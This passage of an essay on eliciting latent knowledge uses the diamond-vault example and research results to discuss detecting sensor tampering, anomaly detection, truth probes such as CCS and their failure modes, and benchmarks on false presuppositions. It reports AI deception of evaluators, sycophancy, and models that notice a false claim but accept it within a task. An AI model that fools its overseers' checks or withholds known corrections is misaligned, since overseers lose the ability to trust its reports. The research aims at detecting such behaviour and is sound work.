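Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. One of their best techniques uses failed tampering. If a robber fools the hardness sensor but not the camera, the measurements disagree, and people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what happened. The probe learns to distinguish these cases from trusted ones. They hope that successful tampering produces similar activity inside the model, so that the probe will detect it too.

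Another technique trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones, using only examples in which every measurement is positive. It relies on fake positives being more unusual in the model's internal representations than real positives.

The score is the chance that a technique ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the vault dataset, with a model of only 350 million parameters, the probe for failed tampering scored 0.93 and the probe for strangeness scored 0.91. A score of 0.93 means that a fake outranks a real diamond in about 7 of every 100 pairs.

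Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how good this is. In one place they say that none of the four techniques comes close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that all four do. They also contradict themselves about the stories, saying first that no technique comes close to such a probe and later that some almost match it. They are consistent only about the edited texts and the programs, where they report that every technique fell short.

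These results don't refute the argument about labels, because the probe for failed tampering relies on the extra assumption that successful fakes resemble failed ones. The vault dataset has 3,000 untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree. A thief who never made a mistake would leave no such examples, and there would be nothing to train the probe on. Roger and colleagues recognize that training an AI to do well on the measurements also discourages it from leaving such evidence. They suggest that people could produce examples of partial tampering themselves, or train a copy of the AI to tamper in a safer environment.

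The benchmark's validation set also excludes cases where the diamond is safe but somebody has rigged a sensor that would have come out positive anyway. These cases would distinguish a diamond detector from a tampering detector, because only the tampering detector should raise the alarm. Roger and colleagues leave them out because either kind of detector would be useful for discouraging tampering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a high score therefore doesn't show whether a probe tracks diamonds. The owner needs to know which it tracks, since she would respond differently to a rigged sensor than to a missing diamond.

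They mention two other limits. The datasets are artificial, and nobody trained an AI to evade the detectors.

### Asking why the picture looks right

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more general approach. People would find the normal reason, in the predictor's computation, why the predicted footage shows a diamond in cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still applies in a new case. If the footage looks right for some other reason, they should be suspicious. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether anyone could tell the two mechanisms apart efficiently enough for this to work.

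Choosing among the three readings of "diamond" here means choosing how detailed the normal reason should be. If the reason is "something sparkling is in front of the camera", the imitation counts as normal. If it is "a crystal of carbon is reflecting light", the imitation is an anomaly but another real diamond isn't. If it is "the stone that was there has stayed there", any swap is an anomaly. The trusted cases don't determine which reason to use, because all three apply to them.

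An anomaly also doesn't show that the diamond is gone. If somebody plays a recording to the camera while the diamond is still on the pedestal, the footage has an abnormal cause, but the true answer is still "yes". The detector can warn the owner not to trust the footage, but she then needs another way to find out where the diamond is.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors of this general type on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways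 to evaluate them.

A method may pick up whatever is most conspicuous inside a model. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported tests on mathematics problems to which researchers had added irrelevant features, such as differences in punctuation or signs of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The methods performed worse, especially when the added features were the most conspicuous, and most methods found the most conspicuous feature instead of the one the researchers had asked for. In the vault, "looks like a diamond to people" could well be more conspicuous than "is carbon", since the predictor's main job is to predict what the camera will show.

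### Describing a better evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) try to improve the answers without looking inside the network. During training, they tell the model how reliable the evaluator is. Afterwards, they tell it that the evaluator is more reliable than any it met in training, and hope it will answer to that standard. If this worked for the vault, the reporter would still be simulating an evaluator, but one that imitations can't fool.

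They tested the idea on one-digit additions. A user proposes an answer, and the model has to say whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* measures how much the evaluator likes agreement. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label showed the model its value. In the test, the label indicated that *s* was 0, so agreeing with a wrong answer would earn nothing.

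| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average doesn't show how widely the runs differed. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. Harris and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it didn't involve faked measurements.

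Harris and colleagues also had an advantage that the owner's trainers lack. They knew whether each sum was correct and used this to calculate the reward, so the model could learn from cases where the truth and the evaluator's preference differed. Nobody can produce such cases when the imitation is perfect. The model could read that the evaluator is infallible about diamonds, but its training would not show whether such an evaluator checks for carbon or only for the properties people can see.

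## Unintended fillers inside the network

A fake diamond satisfies only the clauses that people can check. People could instead look inside the predictor for the variable that tracks the diamond, but they would need a description to recognize it. That description is also a role, and the candidates to fill it are parts of the network. If it mentions only how the variable relates to other variables, or how answers relate to each other, far too many parts will fit.

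### A role made only of structure

The mathematician Max Newman found this fault in a theory of Bertrand Russell's. Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) explains structure using a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though the people aren't dots and acquaintance isn't a line.

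On Russell's view, all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation *R* gives its objects a certain structure *W*. Newman objected that this is trivial. Given the right number of objects, we can always make up a relation with the structure *W* by listing the pairs it holds between. So on Russell's view, we would know only how many objects there are.

Suppose the predictor has four variables, *v*₁ to *v*₄, for the locations of a guard, a robber, the diamond and a detective. The guard's location affects where the robber goes, which affects where the diamond ends up, and the detective comes to the vault if he learns that the diamond is gone. An engineer describes them as "four variables that some relation arranges in a chain". Any four variables fit this description, because they can be ordered in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and each order gives a relation that arranges them in a chain.

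The engineer could insist on a real relation instead of an arbitrary list of pairs. Newman anticipated this defence. He took four objects called *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the only links are between *a* and each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation, and it holds between exactly those pairs. In the engineer's case, "has the next number" arranges *v*₁ to *v*₄ in a chain, and would do so however she had numbered them.

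The remaining defence is that only important relations count, but Russell couldn't say what makes a relation important if nothing is known about it except which objects it links. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote a letter in which Russell concedes that his claims were "either false or trivial". He added that he had also been assuming that the unperceived world is continuous in space and time with what we perceive.

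### A scrambled dictionary

Hilary Putnam later reached a similar conclusion about language. Demopoulos and Friedman set out one version of his argument, which starts with a consistent theory whose observable consequences are all true and assumes that some abstract model of the theory has exactly as many objects as the world. We can then pair each object in the model with an object in the world, and let the theory's terms for unobservable things refer to whatever is paired with what they refer to in the model. This makes the theory true without teaching us anything about the world.

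Another version reassigns words that already refer to something. In PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, "cat" might apply to cherries instead of cats, with the references of other words changing to match. Putnam thought this result discredited a certain realist picture of how words connect with the world. He didn't accept that reference is really so indeterminate.

We can apply the rearrangement to the predictor's four variables. Suppose the guard and the diamond are in the vault, and the robber and the detective are outside. The intended dictionary pairs each name with the variable for that person or thing, and pairs "is in the vault" with *v*₁ and *v*₃. We then shift every reference by one, so *v*₁ becomes *v*₂, *v*₂ becomes *v*₃, *v*₃ becomes *v*₄ and *v*₄ becomes *v*₁.

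| Words | Intended dictionary | Scrambled dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the guard | *v*₁ | *v*₂ |
| the robber | *v*₂ | *v*₃ |
| the diamond | *v*₃ | *v*₄ |
| the detective | *v*₄ | *v*₁ |
| is in the vault | *v*₁, *v*₃ | *v*₂, *v*₄ |

"The diamond is in the vault" is true under both dictionaries, since *v*₃ is on the intended list and *v*₄ is on the scrambled one. "The robber is in the vault" is false under both. The same goes for relations. If "fears" holds between *v*₂ and *v*₁ in the intended dictionary, it holds between *v*₃ and *v*₂ in the scrambled one, so the robber fears the guard under both. The truth values of longer sentences depend only on those of these simple ones, so every sentence has the same truth value under both dictionaries. There are 23 such scrambled dictionaries, one for each way of rearranging the variables.

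The scramble also works after a theft if we replace the fixed list with a rule that counts a variable as "in the vault" when the variable before it has the value "inside" (*v*₄ comes before *v*₁). "The diamond is in the vault" is then true exactly when *v*₃ has the value "inside", as in the intended dictionary.

A reporter with this dictionary would therefore give the owner the same answers as the direct translator, so the owner would have no reason to mind. Putnam's argument shows that true sentences don't settle what their words refer to, but the scramble alone doesn't produce a false answer. The danger comes from dictionaries that agree with the intended one only on the sentences people have checked. Suppose that in training the detective came to the vault whenever the diamond was gone and stayed away otherwise. A reporter could then read "the diamond is in the vault" as "the detective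 is not at the vault" and match every label. If a theft went unnoticed, the detective would stay away and the reporter would tell the owner that the stolen diamond was still in the vault.

### Training as a search for an interpretation

We can describe any reporter as a dictionary that matches the sentences in the teacher's answers to things inside the network for them to be about. Training searches for a dictionary that makes those sentences true.

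In ordinary translation, speakers of both languages can point out a mistake. Here only the teacher can, because the predictor has no way to signal that a variable stood for something else. So training may give the reporter the wrong dictionary, even if the reporter always answers exactly according to it.

More labels and a penalty on complexity will remove many accidental matches, including the one with the detective if the training cases include a theft that he missed but the teacher noticed. They may not remove a reporter that builds its dictionary on demand:

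1. Work out what the teacher would answer.
2. Construct an interpretation of the network that makes this answer true.
3. Give the answer.

The second step is possible in principle because Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. The theorem doesn't guarantee such an interpretation within a particular finite network, but a short list of answers about the vault is easy to satisfy. If the teacher would say that the diamond is in the vault and the robber isn't, the reporter can pick any two variables to stand for them and count only the first as "in the vault". If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect imitation tomorrow and the teacher would still say "yes", the reporter can choose a new interpretation that makes that answer true.

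Such a reporter passes as a translator because each answer is true under the dictionary it used, but its answers are always those of a human simulator. It is unclear why training would produce the second step, since the first already supplies the answer and a penalty on computation should favor skipping the second. A network might learn to construct suitable interpretations directly from patterns in the teacher's answers, without a separate model of the teacher, but this is speculation. The example is more useful as a warning that one proposed safeguard, requiring answers to be true under some interpretation of the network, achieves nothing if the reporter may choose a new interpretation for each question.

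Requiring the same dictionary for every question and case is a better safeguard, since it rules out building a new one on demand. But a stable dictionary could still follow the wrong variable.

### Teaching the reporter to read the network

One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the answers of experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a network carry out its computations. Trainers would ask the reporter about a piece of the network and compare its answer with that of an expert who has examined the piece. They would start with small pieces and work up to the predictor's conclusions about the vault, hoping that the reporter learns the experts' methods and can apply them to pieces nobody has examined.

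This deals with the one-sided feedback, because the labels now depend on the network's contents as well as the footage, so a reporter that ignored the predictor's variables would do badly. A reporter trained on these labels would still copy any systematic mistake the experts make, and the field may not be mature enough to supply experts on large pieces of the network. The step from small pieces to large ones also resembles the original step from easy cases to hard ones. An expert who can explain how the network detects an edge in a picture may not be able to tell a variable for diamonds from one for things that look like diamonds.

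A second proposal is to record when each variable first appears and follow it through training. The history of a word can help settle what it names. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, if trainers are about to show the predictor cats for the first time, they can look for a new group of connections that responds to cats. They would then give the reporter its own earlier interpretations of that group, the group's earlier states, and the training data from before and after.

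Trainers could use the history to catch a scrambled dictionary that pairs "diamond" with a variable for eggs, if that variable appeared while the predictor was learning about eggs. The history is less helpful for distinguishing similar interpretations. Every real diamond in the footage also looked like a diamond, so a variable that appeared with the first diamond could track either property. Trainers would also have to introduce subjects one at a time, which restricts how they train the predictor, and watch for variables whose function changes later. If the predictor reorganized its whole ontology at once, the old interpretations might not help trainers understand the new variables.

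These remedies seem worth combining, since a record of where a variable came from would give the experts more evidence. But both rely on people to recognize the right interpretation, and so far those people have no criterion for what makes one right.

### Fixing some words first

David Lewis answers this by starting with words we already understand and holding their meanings fixed, as he did in reply to Winnie's proof that a theory can't have just one realization. He adds in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that the proof would threaten his view only if none of the already understood words in a theory applied to both observable and unobservable things, and he thinks words that apply to both are everywhere.

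The engineer can use the same answer by replacing "some relation" in her description with "influences", in its ordinary sense. She then changes the variables one at a time and sees what else changes. If every influence passes down the chain, changing *v*₁ affects three other variables, *v*₂ two, *v*₃ one and *v*₄ none. Only one of the 24 possible orders fits these results. If the network contained another chain of the same length, she would need more old words to distinguish them, such as "responds to footage of a stone".

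Putnam's general objection to answers of this kind was that any extra requirement is itself a piece of theory, so a scrambled dictionary can reinterpret its words too. If the engineer adds the sentence "the variables influence each other in a chain", some meaning of "influence" will make it true of any order she chooses.

Lewis replies that the interpretation must conform to the requirement itself, and that making a sentence about the requirement come true is not enough. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this wholly persuasive, although he doubts that the rest of Lewis's account gives the right contents for our thoughts. He points out that the requirement is part of an outside description of how speakers relate to the world, and that the speakers themselves don't have to believe it.

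Trainers can test whether a reporter's answers depend on a variable in the predictor by changing that variable and rewarding the reporter for changing its answer accordingly. Adding "the word 'diamond' refers to the variable that tracks diamonds" to the teacher's answers doesn't test this, because it only gives the reporter one more sentence to make true.

Even this test is weaker than it looks, because it takes the four variables for granted. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* ask whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm. They look for a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, under which changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network. The map can combine the network's numbers in complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions,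 such a map exists between any neural network and any algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and connects it with Putnam's 1988 claim that simple theories of computation are trivial. These results show that causal requirements don't remove the triviality if the map is unrestricted, though many philosophers had presumed they would.

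Most researchers use only linear maps, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a weighted sum of the network's numbers. That excludes most of the trivial cases, but it assumes that networks store information this way. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Natural kinds, ours and the predictor's

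Lewis faced the same choice about language, and he proposed preferring interpretations on which words stand for natural properties, those that group things by objective similarity. "Crystal of carbon" does this fairly well, unlike "crystal of carbon before 2030 or glass afterwards". The best interpretation balances making people's beliefs true against giving their words natural referents.

Naturalness can justify an interpretation on which some of the teacher's labels are false. For example, the thermal tester passed 20 pieces of moissanite as diamond. If "diamond" means "stone that conducts heat well", all 1,000 labels are true, and if it means "crystal of carbon", 980 are. Lewis's rule can still favor the second meaning if carbon crystals are a natural enough group to outweigh the 20 false labels, though he doesn't say how much weight truth and naturalness should each get.

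Lewis's proposal comes close to the view that Newman thought absurd, since it makes some relations important as a matter of basic fact. Lewis is in a better position than Russell, because he never claimed that we know only structure. Stalnaker thinks Lewis's assumption is hard to deny, since it is only the assumption that some groupings are more natural than others, whatever our theories are. Someone who denies this will complain that Lewis has assumed what he needed to prove. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations.

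An engineer can leave that dispute unsettled, but she needs to know whether the predictor's natural groupings are the ones people have words for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason for optimism. It adapts an old argument about science, that the success of our theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Neural networks also predict new data well, which would be just as much a miracle if their internal representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world.

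The argument supports some correspondence with the world, but not necessarily with human categories. A variable for how strongly a stone bends light corresponds to something real and helps predict footage, yet it groups diamonds with moissanite. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents give more reason to expect a match with human categories, because their theorem connects one observer's concept with another's, but only under the conditions already described.

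The property that is simpler to define in physics may be harder to express in the predictor's variables. In the language of physics, "crystal of carbon" has a short definition, while "looks like a diamond to people" would require a description of human eyes and brains. But a predictor trained on footage might have a single variable for how a stone looks and need a complicated function to express what it consists of. A penalty on complexity would then push the reporter towards appearances. For naturalness to favor diamonds, trainers have to measure it by similarities in the world, not by how easily a property can be read from the network.

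### Looking for truth by its logic

Researchers have tried to find the concept of truth inside language models from its structure alone. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity without specifying which answers were correct. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and supposed that few other features of a language model would behave this way.

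Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "no" (*x*⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and record its internal activity. Subtract the average activity for "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no", so that the last word itself is less conspicuous.
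3. Train a simple probe that turns the activity into a number *p* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

For each question, training tries to minimize

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes low confidence. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts scores 0.25, one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 scores 0, the best possible score.

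Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, after a correction for favoring one reply, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the text, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

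The role already looked too weak because the formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is "true" and which is "false". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, although they describe a way to settle the question in principle using "and" sentences.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect score by following any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe sets *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*, so the two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, which is all the score requires. For ten questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, and all of them fill the role equally well. The paper's second theorem, for a slightly corrected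 version of the formula, shows how to turn any probe into one that follows an arbitrary rule without changing its score.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but a simple probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find the rest. Which probe training finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's activity. So Farquhar and colleagues planted other features in the text to see what the method picked up. They used three language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting values. They also tried principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard ways of finding groups in data, which don't use the logic of negation.

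| Change to the text | Result in the largest model |
| --- | --- |
| "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, after each film review | Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Many CCS probes identified the added word every time. |
| A sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, chosen at random | The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. |
| Examples in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism | Almost half the CCS probes followed Alice on companies. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic. |
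| An instruction to take questions literally | Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions improved. |

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still present. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis more often than their accuracies alone would explain, which suggests that the logic of negation contributed little to CCS's results.

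Alice's opinion is the most worrying of the planted features. To predict what people write, a language model has to track what they believe, and a sensible person's beliefs obey the laws of logic. Adding clauses about "and" and "or" to the role may therefore not exclude such beliefs. But Farquhar and colleagues admit they don't know whether the probe tracked Alice's opinion. It might have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one at the end of the text, so at least two features fit their own description of what the probe found.

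These experiments used models that are now old and planted unusually obvious distractions, but the two theorems don't depend on the model. More recent work has mostly used probes trained on labelled statements, which makes the role stronger, but probes can still find the wrong filler. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements without "not" separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer of a model onwards. The probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly all the negated versions of those statements backwards. That could happen if they had learned to detect whether two things belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false.

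The failure went away in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is also encouraging, since its probes carried over well to logically transformed statements and to question answering. It examines whether all language models represent truth as a single direction, and casts doubt on an earlier conclusion that blamed failures on the probing techniques. If some models have no such direction, improving the probes won't reveal one.

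Negated statements are a good test of a probe, because its success on the statements it was trained on is little evidence that it tracks truth. Even a probe that passes this test has been trained only on statements whose truth people could check, and these don't include statements about a perfect imitation.

### Two good fillers, or a weak description

When several parts of a network fit a description, the reporter shouldn't always mention them all. If "diamond" could equally well mean mined or laboratory-grown stones, the owner benefits from hearing about both, but not from hearing that her question could also be read as being about the detective.

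We can tell these situations apart by adding clauses that speakers already accept and seeing which candidates remain. For example, speakers accept that a film review doesn't become favorable because someone writes "Shed" after it, or because Alice changes her mind.

| What the probe follows | Opposite answers get opposite values | Ignores an irrelevant word | Ignores Alice's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
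| "Banana" or "Shed" | yes | no | yes |
| Alice's opinion | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the review is favorable | yes | yes | yes |

CCS used only the first clause, which all three candidates satisfy. Adding the other two clauses leaves only the intended candidate, so the original description was too weak. The question "Did Sherlock Holmes live in Baker Street?" is different. A model might separately represent what is true in the stories and what is true in history. Both representations can obey logic and not depend on Alice, and people use "true" in both ways. Here the reporter should answer for both, explaining that Holmes lived there in the stories but never existed.

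Treating strays as legitimate readings would also break the procedure for doubly filled roles. Suppose "the diamond" could refer to any of the predictor's four variables while "is in the vault" keeps its intended meaning. If the guard and the diamond are both inside, "the diamond is in the vault" is true on two readings and false on two. By Field's rule, the sentence is then neither true nor false, even though the diamond is in the vault.

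The added clauses have to come from how people use the word. Otherwise, an engineer who keeps adding clauses until only one candidate is left could exclude lab-grown diamonds by requiring that the stone formed underground.

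## How language models answer questions with false or ambiguous assumptions

A reporter that follows the right variable still has to tell the asker when nothing fills a role or when two things do. Researchers have tested whether language models give these replies, using questions that presuppose something false and questions that have several meanings.

The early datasets consist of questions that people really asked. AmbigQA (2020) drew on a large collection of search queries and showed that over half were ambiguous, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). Two datasets from 2023 cover false presuppositions, CREPE with questions from a Reddit forum and (QA)² with search queries.

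### How a reply gets its grade

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, have another language model grade each reply from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, 1 means that the reply ignores or reinforces it, and 5 means that the reply clearly identifies it and explains why it is false. For a sound question, 5 means that the reply doesn't try to correct anything, and 1 means that it wrongly does. Here is how the scale would apply to a made-up pair of questions:

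| Question | Reply | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is Venus's largest moon called? | Neith. | 1 |
| What is Venus's largest moon called? | It has none. Astronomers once reported a moon and named it Neith, but they were mistaken. | 5 |
| What is Jupiter's largest moon called? | Ganymede. | 5 |
| What is Jupiter's largest moon called? | Jupiter has no moons. | 1 |

Medical benchmarks use coarser scales. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) scores a reply 1 if it corrects the patient's false assumption, 0 if the model seems to notice the assumption but doesn't fully address it, and −1 if the model misses it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) scores a reply 1 or 0 for each false assumption in a patient's question and requires the judge to copy out the sentences that address it.

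One of Su and Cardie's examples of an ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Their judge records whether a reply contains an answer, a clarifying question, or a refusal or request for more information. "Aileen Quinn", who played Annie in 1982, is only an answer, while "Which film do you mean?" is a clarifying question. A reply that lists all three films with their actresses would apparently also count as only an answer, even though it reveals the ambiguity. The vault's owner needed this sort of reply when she had two kinds of stone. A low rate of clarifying questions therefore doesn't show that a model hid the ambiguity.

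*RPCBench* (2026), a test for models that make recommendations, also grades how well a model identifies what is wrong with a request. It separates requests that leave out a detail, so that several candidates fit, from requests that depend on an attribute missing from the system's records. The second fault is closer to missing information than to a concept that nothing fits, because the records don't show whether anything has the attribute. The benchmark reports how often a model notices a fault and, for those cases only, how precisely it locates the fault on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose a model notices 60 of 100 faults and scores 2 on 30 of them, 1 on 20 and 0 on 10. Its detection rate is 60%, and its score for locating faults, which leaves out the 40 it missed, is (2 × 30 + 20) / (2 × 60), or 67%.

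### How often models accept the assumption

*PhantomBench* (2026) is the closest test of what models do when nothing fits a concept. It consists of more than 60,000 invented terms that sound plausible but name nothing. None of the 21 models tested reliably declined to answer questions about them. Models often recognized that a thing didn't exist when asked whether it existed, but did worse when asked about one of its attributes. "Where is the diamond?" is the harder kind of question, because it asks for a location. The largest model in each family invented answers more often than the smaller ones.

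A model can be cautious in general without being cautious about false premises, and vice versa. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model running on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

Some newer models do much better at rejecting nonsense. Arena describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms in combinations that make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, the share of replies that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 91%, compared with 43% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. The best OpenAI and Google models both scored 48%.

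This ranking has two weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, and the judges agreed on only about 80% of outcomes. The more serious weakness is that every question was nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would have scored 100%.

It is less clear whether reasoning at length before answering helps. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims, using five queries for each that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. A judge recorded whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2–11%, but the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. When the query demanded an article, they failed to challenge 37–70%.

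Part of this gain may come from a greater tendency to reject claims. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so this can't be the whole explanation.

*AbstentionBench* found the opposite effect on a different measure. Across 20 datasets, training models to reason made them 24% less likely, on average, to abstain when they should. Arena likewise found that reasoning made several model families worse at detecting nonsense. These results are compatible, because a model can get better at contradicting false claims while getting worse at declining to answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues also found that reasoning led to fewer neutral replies. A reporter needs both abilities, because it should respond to an empty role with a denial and to silence with "I can't tell".

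### Models that challenge too much

A model can also do well on questions with false presuppositions by challenging the assumptions of every question. Wang and colleagues compared several methods for catching false presuppositions, most of which list a question's assumptions and then check each one. In almost every setting, a method that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on questions without them.

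The weak point was checking whether presuppositions were true. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions in the cancer questions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions about facts from Wikidata, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones.

Even with the better pair of figures, the checker would often object wrongly in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found that about 13 had a false presupposition. If each question had just one presupposition, the checker would catch about 12 of the 13 false ones (13 × 0.937) and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones (87 × 0.237), so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

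To estimate everyday performance, Wang and colleagues gave questions with false presuppositions a weight of 0.13 and sound ones 0.87. By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method. This result assumes that mistakes on both kinds of question are equally bad. If accepting a false presupposition is more than 6.7 times as bad as wrongly challenging a sound one (0.87 / 0.13), it is worth losing a point on sound questions to gain one on questions with false presuppositions.

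They also point out that false presuppositions may be more common in medicine or law than in ordinary conversations. Datasets can instead overstate the problem. The instructions for generating *Cancer-Myth* questions specified hard presuppositions that could trigger a model's errors, so failure rates on those questions don't measure how often patients get bad answers.

### Correcting a claim, then going along with it

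A model may accept a false assumption because it hasn't detected the error, or despite having detected it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by presenting 300 false claims both alone and as part of a routine task. The task included some background, a description of the desired output, and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. The last column of this table gives the share of claims that a model corrected when they stood alone but accepted in a task.

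| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task | Corrected alone, accepted in a task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.1, for example, corrected 289 of the claims when they stood alone, but accepted 259 of those 289 when they were part of a task. A reporter with this fault might tell the owner that there are no diamonds if she asks, but still write that her diamond is in excellent condition if she requests a paragraph about it for an insurance form.

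This is good evidence that models sometimes withhold a correction they are able to give. The rates are harder to interpret. They may overstate the risk from any single request, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number of tries before a model gave way ranged from one to four. The researchers also told the models not to add comments, which is close to asking for the failure that the test counts. A person filling in a form under the same instruction might leave out the correction too.

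Chen and colleagues then examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity on 134 false claims that it corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they were part of a task. Its activity at the false claim was almost the same in both conditions, and so was the pattern of probabilities it assigned to the words. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error either way. Low word probabilities are weak evidence for this, because a model can also assign them to an unusual truth.

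They also took the average difference in internal activity between the two conditions and added it to the network while it wrote its reply. This raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, which shows that the model could often produce the correction even within a task. It doesn't show that the added difference controls honesty specifically. Because only one condition had a task, adding the difference may partly have made the network behave as though there were no task.

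Other models struggle to identify the false assumption even when asked directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions, all from the CREPE dataset. When asked whether each question's premise was sound, four models ranked a random false-premise question as more doubtful than a random sound one 64–67% of the time, and the fifth did so 43% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A model instructed to check premises before answering challenged sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%.

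A probe that read the models' internal activity did somewhat better, at 69–73%. Using it to decide when to give the instruction tripled the share of challenges that were correct. So the models contained some information that their answers didn't reveal, though much less than we would imply by saying that they "know".

Chen and Wagner tested models of different sizes on different kinds of questions. A plainly false statement on its own is easier to reject than an assumption embedded in a Reddit question. A test of whether a reporter conceals something should therefore first establish, for each question, that the reporter can identify the false assumption.

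### Recognizing two meanings without mentioning them

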